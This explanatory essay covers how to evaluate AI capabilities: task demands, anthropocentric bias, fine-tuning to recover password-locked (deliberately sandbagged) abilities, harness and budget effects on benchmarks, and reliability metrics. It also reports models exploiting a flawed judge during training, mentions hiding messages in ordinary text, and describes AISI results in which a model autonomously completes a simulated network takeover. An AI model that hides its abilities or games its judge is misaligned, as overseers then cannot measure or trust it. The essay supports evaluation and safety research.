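Across the 17 models, larger ones did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model can fairly be credited with understanding other minds only if its results don't depend on what the character knows. Taken literally, that standard would exclude people, since adults also find the true-belief stories somewhat harder, though the difference is much smaller. Even so, a score from a single cell of the table, whether 19% or 94%, is poor evidence of whether the model can track beliefs.

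A model may also fail because it misunderstands what the test asks it to do. In an n-back test, someone sees a series of items, such as letters, and says whether each matches the one n places earlier. GPT-3.5 did worse at two and three places back, and one team of researchers took this as a sign that its working memory is limited, as people's is. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2025) examined a range of open models and traced poor performance at least partly to models that did not understand the task or did not keep doing it. Such a misunderstanding would produce the same low score as a poor memory.

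### Anthropocentric bias

When a language model succeeds, people readily look for hidden explanations such as memorisation, but they are less inclined to do so when it fails. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that this difference is often a bias. It comes partly from a reasonable wish to avoid treating models as human, but it leads evaluators to judge models by human standards without justification.

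Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under fair testing conditions. In an earlier preprint (2024), they wrote "ideal conditions" instead. The change excludes conditions that are ideal only because the model gets lucky, for example when the right answers happen to be common words.

One form of the bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is overlooking causes of failure other than a lack of competence, such as Hu and Frank's task demands. Comparisons with people can also involve unequal demands. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models saw only the test sentences. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Test conditions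 therefore affect results even on nested clauses, which some linguists use to argue that the distinction between competence and performance doesn't fit language models.

A model can also fail because its computation is limited. A student may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it easily on paper, and a model may likewise fail when it must answer at once but succeed when it can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf show the same effect in an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the "____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" for the blank when it had only a few repetitions, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", when it had more. The dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments is also partly about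 how far limits on output explain failures.

A model can also fail because one process inside it disrupts another, which is called mechanistic interference. Researchers have found this in small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. During training, a network can learn a general method of addition while it still holds memorised answers to particular sums. The memorised answers cause errors on new sums until further training removes them.

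The other form of the bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it reaches the right answer by a method that people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf would say that a model can add if it has a general method that works for new numbers, however strange that method is.

They define conditions as fair if the mechanisms for the core competence can work without interference from auxiliary factors, so anyone applying the definition must first decide what belongs to the core. Researchers have disagreed about this for letter puzzles. Language models can continue patterns such as ABC to ABE, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they do worse when the puzzle uses a reordered alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting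 positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without tools. Both groups accept that the scores fell but disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or an extra demand.

### Can an excuse be tested?

If an evaluator can always attribute a failure to something other than a missing ability, the claim that a model has the ability becomes untestable. Millière and Rathkopf consider a narrower version of this objection, about interference. A critic might say that they are too charitable, and that a model has only a fragile competence if a bad method often overrides its good one. Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can isolate the good method inside the network and show that it works, even if something else sometimes suppresses its output.

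That is a good reply for small addition networks, where researchers have analyzed the mechanism in detail. Outside evaluators can't analyze a commercial model that way. The reply may also matter little to a user, who gets a wrong answer either way.

A better answer to the general objection is to treat each excuse as a prediction. If a model fails on the reordered alphabet because of the counting, it should do much better with a program that counts for it. If it still fails, its defenders need another explanation. They should name the obstacle before seeing the new result, and they must remove it without revealing the answer.

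*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* tests whether failures on ten complex tasks come from earlier steps by supplying the correct answers to those steps. Among 12 leading models, the average success rate on cognitive tasks rose from 41% to 72%, so more than half of the failures had come from the earlier steps. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72 to 75% of the errors remained, which suggests that the models were bad at the tasks even when the earlier steps were correct. Supplying the answer to one crucial step was often enough to raise accuracy substantially, in one example from 27% to 65%.

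The same experiment also shows why an evaluator needs a control. When the researchers gave the models incorrect answers to the earlier steps, 10 of the 12 models did better on the cognitive tasks than with no help. Part of the improvement may therefore come from seeing how the problem breaks into steps, whether or not the answers are right. Without this comparison, the researchers might have attributed all of the improvement to removing earlier mistakes.

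### Failures that come from a tendency

Some models can do a task but tend to do something else. Refusal is the most familiar example, but other tendencies can look more like incompetence. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* describes a choice between a guaranteed $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. Even if both can do the arithmetic perfectly, a very cautious model will take the guaranteed $10 and a reckless one will gamble on the $500, so training them in arithmetic would not help.

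The paper extends item response theory to cover such cases. The chance of success is highest when the propensity is within some range, and it falls on both sides:

P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper ends of the range that suits the task, a is how sharply the chance of success falls outside that range, and A is a constant that makes the highest chance of success 100%. On the paper's scale of risk aversion, the range for the choice above runs from −3 to 1. A model at either end has roughly an even chance of choosing correctly.

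The researchers pushed six families of models towards one tendency or its opposite, then tested them on easy questions so that few failures would come from a lack of ability. They predicted performance better from ability and tendency together than from either alone. An evaluator who estimates only ability has to count every failure caused by caution as a sign that the model is less able.

### Elicitation and its limits

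An evaluator who suspects that a model failed a task it can do usually improves the elicitation, starting with the prompt because that takes the least work. She can also give the model a larger token budget, or tools for the parts of the task it handles badly.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a particular kind of task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. As with prompts, the evaluator needs separate tasks for the final test.

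*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a capability evaluation as a way to find an upper limit on what a model will do in use. For that purpose, underestimating the limit is dangerous, while overestimating it is only inconvenient. In considering when prompting is enough, the essay discusses "helpful-only" models, which developers train to do whatever the user asks. This training probably removes a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because that reluctance shows up in many training examples. It is less likely to remove a habit that appears in only a few tasks, because the training may not include them.

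Fine-tuning uncovers more hidden abilities, but a higher score afterwards is ambiguous because the training may have taught the model a new skill instead. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by hiding an ability themselves and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained models to show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, the models performed like weaker ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password.

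Some of this training used high-quality examples, and some used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. Training on Llama 7B's answers still raised the locked models' scores above Llama 7B's own. The researchers knew that the locked models already had the ability, because they had hidden it, so the result shows that fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the training examples don't fully display. The scores alone wouldn't prove that the ability was already there, because a model trained on a weaker model's answers can sometimes outperform it by learning its method without its mistakes.

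Redwood Research warns against relying too much on such experiments. Researchers designed these models to underperform, and an ability a model fails to show for some other reason may respond differently to training. Researchers can also check only for abilities they already know how to bring out, because they need the model's full performance for comparison. Redwood Research suggests testing several kinds of hidden ability, which would give more confidence than testing one.

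Fine-tuning can also fail to bring out an ability that isn't deliberately hidden. The training examples may be worse than what the model could do unaided. For example, if a model is better than people at a task, learning to imitate them may hold it back. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples, but it needs a reliable judge. A judge who can't recognise the best work won't reward it, and the model may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Redwood Research thinks this may become a problem only when models are far better than people, because a person can spend a week judging or improving on what a model produces in five minutes.

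Models may also succeed by methods that people wouldn't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. A model that learned to work like the experts might lose a habit that works well for it. In principle, reinforcement learning can discover such methods, but it may not find a good one if there are too many possibilities. The essay's example is hiding a message in ordinary text. There are countless ways to do this, and nobody knows which ones a given model would be good at.

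Another obstacle is the cost of training examples. A few examples are enough to stop a model from refusing, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule. A complicated skill may need far more examples than an evaluator can afford. The tasks she uses to train the model may also differ too much from the ones she uses to test it. If she has only ten dangerous tasks and trains the model on five, the improvement may not carry over to the other five.

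Finally, some abilities might not come from direct training. The essay describes a hypothetical model with a lasting internal memory that learns from experience over several days. It might keep learning for a month, even though nobody trained it over periods that long. Standard training methods work poorly on very long sequences, so an evaluator might have no practical way to train the model to show this ability. This example is speculative, whereas evaluators could encounter the earlier problems of poor examples and unfamiliar methods with existing models.

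### What would justify "cannot"?

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a model lacks an ability. Millière and Rathkopf cite a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can't solve many step-by-step problems if they must answer immediately. Under that condition, no prompt can get around the limit, but a transformer that can write out intermediate steps can solve more of these problems.

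For most tasks there is no such proof, so an evaluator must rely on experiments. Suppose she wants to claim that a model can't repair faults in very large programs. She tries three set-ups with different prompts and tools, and the model fails 100 independent attempts in each. By the rule of three, its success rate is below about 3% in each set-up. She can't pool all 300 failures to claim a limit of 1% for each, because the set-ups differ.

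She then looks for other explanations. A known correct repair passes the scorer. Experienced programmers given the same instructions succeed on most of the tasks, as does a stronger model in the same harness, so the tasks are possible and the set-up works. The logs show that the model attempts the repairs rather than refusing. Its results don't improve when she raises the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million and then 30 million. It fails even when she tells it which file contains the fault, and fine-tuning it on several hundred good repairs doesn't improve its results on new tasks.

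Another prompt might still work, but anyone who believes that the model has the ability now has to explain why none of these changes revealed it. The evaluator could reasonably write that, with the methods she tried, this version of the model cannot repair faults of this kind more than a few percent of the time. She would need a further argument to claim that nobody else could get it to do better.

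Redwood Research suggests basing that argument on a comparison between the model's testers and the people who might later use it. If 100 full-time specialists fail to get dangerous help from a model, then a lone attacker with less skill and the same published methods will probably fail too. A safety report's claim that a model cannot do something depends on this comparison as well as on the test scores. The conclusion becomes less secure as methods improve, so a developer that keeps a model on its own servers should repeat the test and restrict access if the result changes. A developer that has released the model for anyone to download can no longer restrict access, so its testers would have had to match everything that the whole research community might later try.

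## Does the result belong to the model or to the system around it?

A claim about what a model can do needs to make clear what "the model" means. It may mean the trained weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. It may also mean those weights running in a particular harness, or the product that customers buy, with its built-in instructions, tools and safety filters. Their capabilities can differ. For example, the weights alone can't open a folder, but an agent built on them can open one and repair the program inside. A product built on that agent may refuse to make the repair if the program guesses passwords.

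### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin define the model most narrowly. They count only the core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), content filters, hidden instructions and any program that runs the model's code. They consider two copies with the same parameters and architecture to be the same model, whatever machine they run on.

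But copies of a model don't always behave alike. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) describes a study in which one set of weights was run on five inference engines, the programs that carry out a model's calculations. With the same prompts and hardware, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points. Part of the spread came from correctable default settings, and part from tiny numerical differences caused by shortcuts that make an engine faster. Harding and Sharadin set such differences aside as harmless for their argument, but an evaluator ranking two models a few points apart has to account for them.

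Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary between a model and the system around it as largely a convention, so they offer a rule for drawing it. If a feature of the set-up stays the same across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. The tokenizer nearly qualifies, because most evaluators use the one the model was trained with. But some researchers have changed the tokenizer and got better scores on grid puzzles, so Harding and Sharadin don't count it as part of the model.

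The rule works less well for agents. One evaluator may give a model a bare interface, while another gives it a command line, a library of papers and helper agents. Only the weights are common to both, so the rule excludes the harness from the model. But if a leaderboard uses the same harness for every test, and we consider only those tests, the rule counts the harness as part of the model. If the organisers then add a second harness, the rule excludes the first, although the model hasn't changed. Similarly, a safety filter that only the developer can remove counts as part of the model until we include tests the developer ran without it. The rule therefore depends on what evaluators happen to vary, which may have little to do with what produced the result.

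Harding and Sharadin add that a very complex harness, such as one that chains many calls to a model, is better seen as creating a new model. They say this follows from their rule, but a complex harness that one team uses once is not fixed. It seems safer to use "model" only for the weights and to name the harness separately.

### One checkpoint at seven token limits

Verma tested a single checkpoint (a saved set of weights) of the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, changing only the maximum answer length. The prompts, the scoring rule and the method of choosing tokens stayed the same.

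| Limit in tokens | Correct | Answers that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

A score of 0.08% means one correct answer. Eight tokens leave no room to write out the steps, so the score doesn't show that the model can't do school mathematics. It also doesn't show that the model can't solve the problems in eight tokens, because Verma didn't adapt the prompt to the short limit. The model might have scored higher if the prompt had asked for only the number.

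An evaluator can use the last column to see when the token limit no longer affects the score. Verma recommends raising the limit, on problems set aside for this, until almost no answers reach it and the score stops rising. Here that happens somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens, so the 93.18% can reasonably count as what these weights achieve with this prompt.

The right token limit also depends on the model. In a separate run, Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. With a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning left no room for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%. An evaluator who sets the same limit for every model to be fair may therefore penalise those that produce long reasoning.

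### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation published two sets of results for it on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced this benchmark, which replaces the still grids of earlier versions with unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that the model finished 60% of the games.

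According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives models from every developer the same minimal interface. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but it has to decide what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and replaces earlier material with a summary when the conversation grows long (compaction).

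| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is about 36 points. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences in the right-hand column may be due to chance. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

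OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, had already argued that the official harness held its models back. It examined attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI stands to benefit from this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger effect.

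OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. A table compared this with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from the standard harness. OpenAI mentioned two changed settings in a footnote and said they better match real-world use and don't specifically target the benchmark. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% then spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage.

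The tests support comparing Astra's 62.7% with 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for the third model, because all three had the same sparse interface. Under those conditions, Astra plays these games far better than the other two. Its 99.9% supports a different claim, that Astra can learn and finish nearly all of these games efficiently when it keeps its own reasoning. Its lower score was largely due to losing its memory between moves, not to the remaining games being beyond it.

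ARC Prize compared Astra's efficiency with that of about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. This supports a claim of human parity on these games, but only for Astra with the adapter.

TNW also reports that OpenAI declared the era of AGI, or artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, said it was not claiming Astra had reached it. With either harness, the games are a limited test of that ability because they have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people have to learn.

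TNW is only partly right to conclude that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. OpenAI says that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, use both memory features, so customers of those products get something closer to the adapter than to the standard harness. A developer who builds on Astra directly has to choose those features, and may get much weaker performance than the 99.9% score suggests.

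### When the budget is in dollars

Verma's test had a plateau, where a longer limit no longer raised the score. Research problems may not have one within any budget an evaluator can afford. Thomas Bloom catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models one attempt at each. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

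Each attempt had a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The harness provided a command line, algebra software, persistent memory, subagents the model could delegate work to, and 476,000 mathematics papers, but no internet access. A pre-release version of Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%. It disproved conjecture 74 for $218 and proved conjecture 126 for $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

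The researchers then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's set-up. Over all attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68, at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The benchmark result of two out of 68 is a fair basis for comparing Astra with the other four models, because all five had the same budget and number of attempts. The total of five shows what Astra has achieved with more money and more tries, but comparing it with the other models' zero would be unfair because nobody spent an extra $200,000 on them.

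Even the score of two depends on OpenAI's pricing, which is part of neither the weights nor the harness. The test ran before OpenAI had announced Astra's prices, so the researchers used Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had really cost $545 to $572. In that run Astra also disproved number 1, Erdős's oldest problem on the list, but at a true cost of $405, so the researchers removed it from the score. If OpenAI had priced Astra like Sol, the same run would have counted as three successes. The correction is also imperfect, because the budget tool overstated how much money Astra had left, which may have changed how it paced its work.

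This accident also helps to explain the extra successes. Astra proved number 548 in one of three attempts, for $363. But its failed attempt at that problem in the benchmark run had already cost at least $545, so a larger budget can't fully explain the later success. Chance or the altered set-up must have played some part, and the published totals don't separate their effects.

The Lean requirement is also part of the test, and it may hide some mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages as a written proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch accordingly reports that Astra solved about 3% of the problems "in this scaffold, at this budget".

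Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch lists outside solutions separately and doesn't add them to any model's score.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the weights can do, and Fable to learn what ordinary users will get. The document states which version each test used.

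When safeguards block a task, the weights may still be able to do it even though Fable can't. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition of the model, the safeguards are background conditions, so blocking a task doesn't remove the model's ability to do it. Fable's inability lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, but somebody could still find one. A thief who copied the weights would not need a jailbreak to get around filters that run outside them.

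Safeguards can also put another model's answers into the results. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it routed some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An evaluator testing Fable 5 on chemistry might therefore have scored answers from both models. Similarly, OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists a health benchmark score under Fable 5.1's name, although OpenAI used Claude Opus 5 as a fallback when Fable 5.1 refused.

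OpenAI's cybersecurity results for Astra should be read with the same care. Without production safeguards, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The released version refuses to write even a demonstration attack. A government deciding how closely OpenAI should guard the model's weights needs the score without safeguards, but a company that wants to use Astra to test its own defences would be disappointed if it relied on that score.

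### A standard harness or the best available one?

ARC Prize originally argued for a standard harness because a custom one can contain its makers' intelligence. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An entry from ARC Prize itself on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, with "maximum human intelligence" built in, scored 95.3% on the public games. A high score from such a system is mainly evidence of what its builders can do.

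Results from the best available harness instead show what somebody could get done with the model. Buyers care about that, and so do safety teams, because an attacker has no reason to use a minimal interface. Results from the standard harness can be a badly misleading guide to this, as Astra's 62.7% shows.

A standard harness can still favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes it may hurt them more than models that routinely write notes. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, told The Decoder that letting each developer choose its own settings raises "a potential parity issue", which he thought acceptable if developers clearly report the settings and the cost.

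The benchmark may also stop separating the models when they use the best harnesses. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, but the figure is unverified. If these results are sound, Astra's large lead over Opus 5 with the standard harness nearly disappears when each model has the best one. A company choosing between them for its own agent would then want to know how much work the harness took to build and whether it helps on other tasks.

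An evaluator can test whether a harness supplies an ability or only lets the model use one it already has. They can try the harness on tasks its makers have never seen, as in the Duke example, or put a weaker model in it. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score only to 38.3% on the public games, so memory alone doesn't solve them. It also matters who wrote the strategy. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code. It wrote its own maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together, which is fair, since its human testers had no such tools. But the harness only let Astra run programs that it had devised itself.

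There is often no single correct way to divide an improvement in score between the model and the harness. Suppose an old model scores 10% in a plain harness and 40% in a better one, while a new model scores 60% and 100%. If the model is changed first, it adds 50 points and the harness then adds 40. If the harness is changed first, it adds 30 points and the model then adds 60. The split depends on the order because the better harness raises the new model's score by more than it raises the old model's. Publishing all four scores avoids having to choose an order.

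## How often must a model succeed to count as able?

A model may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even when the evaluator fixes the weights, the harness and the budget. The evaluator then has to decide how often the model must succeed to count as able to do the task. Harding and Sharadin require reliability but don't specify a success rate. The right rate depends largely on how people will use the output, and especially on whether they can check it and try again.

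### One success or no failures

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which leads to two formulas:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success in all k attempts) = p^k

A model with a 30% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 0.0006% chance of succeeding every time. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that deal with customers, introduced pass^k for work that needs consistency. The paper describes pass@k as suitable for work such as programming, where tests can identify a correct answer.

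A mathematician who wants a proof needs only one valid attempt. If a computer checks the proofs, as Lean did for the Erdős conjectures, the failed attempts cost money but do no other harm. But if an airline's AI agent changes 100 bookings a day and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get through only about 13% of days without a mistake. It would need a success rate of 99.3% to have an even chance of a day without mistakes.

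Much work falls between these cases because a person has to check each result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the cost per success, including failed attempts and the time people spend on review. Suppose an attempt costs $5, a programmer's review of it costs $20, and the model succeeds 30% of the time. A success then takes 3.3 attempts on average and costs about $83. If the programmer could do the job herself for $60, the model isn't worth using, even though it can do the task.

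Evaluators don't know p, so they estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, those runs form 45 pairs, of which three contain two successes and 24 contain at least one. The estimated chance of succeeding on both of two attempts is therefore 3/45, or 7%, and the estimated chance of succeeding at least once is 24/45, or 53%. This method works only if earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged. If an agent cancels the wrong booking on its first attempt, its second attempt starts with that booking already gone.

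The formulas also apply to one task at a time, and applying them to an average over many tasks can give badly wrong results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of its attempts. If it had that chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row about 0.002% of the time. The paper's estimate is 46.89%, because Astra nearly always succeeds on some tasks and seldom succeeds on others.

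The best model in this test depends on the measure. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once (93.89%), but its estimated chance of 20 successes in a row was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of such a streak, at 47.53%. A firm that can check every result cheaply might prefer Kimi-K3, while one that wants to let the agent work unsupervised should prefer Opus 5.

Those estimates are somewhat generous. The paper appears to raise the observed success rate on each task to the twentieth power, so a task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 still adds to its total. GPT-5.2 gets 11.75% by this method, although it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) on every attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even success in every observed run does not establish a true rate of 100%. By the reasoning behind the rule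 of three, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

Researchers don't agree on which measure to call "capability". *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses the word for at least one success in three attempts, and calls three out of three "reliability". Many models scored two to three times lower on reliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses "capability" for the average success rate, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats success on every attempt as a pessimistic bound on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency separately from success, so an agent that failed every time would count as perfectly consistent.

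In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose numerical thresholds for whether a model can solve a given problem. They call the model incapable if its chance of success is below about 2.3%, the upper limit that the rule of three gives after 128 failures in a row. They call the problem feasible if the chance is at least 12.5%, because the model can then expect, on average, one success in eight attempts. But a model with a 12.5% chance would fail all eight attempts about a third of the time, which hardly fits their description of such problems as reliably solvable.

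Their thresholds also depend on the numbers 128 and eight, which another evaluator could change. In their example, a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, so they would call it incapable. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time, and the problem becomes feasible. Yet with a thousand attempts and a way to check them, the model before this training would have about a 91% chance of solving the problem at least once.

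### Three successes in ten attempts

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

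Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the underlying success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, ten more attempts would have about an even chance of producing at least one success. At 65%, at least one success would be almost certain, but the chance of ten in a row would still be only about 1.4%. The result is therefore strong evidence that Mythos Preview can sometimes complete the attack but can't do so dependably.

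An attacker may need a model to succeed only some of the time, because he can tell whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't. If the true success rate is 30% and failed attacks leave the target unchanged, nine attempts would give him a 96% chance of at least one success. AISI's simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. On a real network, the first failure might lead staff to close the gap the model was using, which would make later attempts less likely to succeed.

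AISI takes these conditions into account when it says that Mythos Preview can autonomously attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once it has access to the network. AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A company that wanted to use the model to test its own security would need a higher success rate than an attacker would. At 30%, the model would fail to take over a vulnerable network in seven out of ten runs, and the company might wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

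AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The gap between the two Mythos Preview versions is weak evidence of improvement on its own, because two versions with the same true success rate would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, AISI's other simulated network, are better evidence. The earlier version never completed it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts.

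When a task has many steps, a small improvement in each one can greatly change the overall success rate. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% success rate on each step to finish the attack in 30% of its attempts. To finish in 60%, it would need 98.4%. The real steps surely differ in difficulty, but this shows how a modest gain in skill might double the number of completed attacks.

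### METR's time horizon

METR's measure combines results from many tasks by estimating how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take people a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours.

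METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead. Each AI model made about eight attempts at every task, and METR marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR set a pass mark based on human performance.

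METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, meaning the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, but the difficulty of a task comes from human working time rather than from the models' answers. The time horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

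On the original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the whole curve. At 27 minutes the chance of success is 80%, so (27/289)^β must equal 1/4, where 289 is the 50% horizon in minutes. Therefore

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

For an eight-hour task, t is 480 minutes and (480/289)^0.58 is about 1.35. The predicted chance of success is 1/2.35, or about 43%.

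| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

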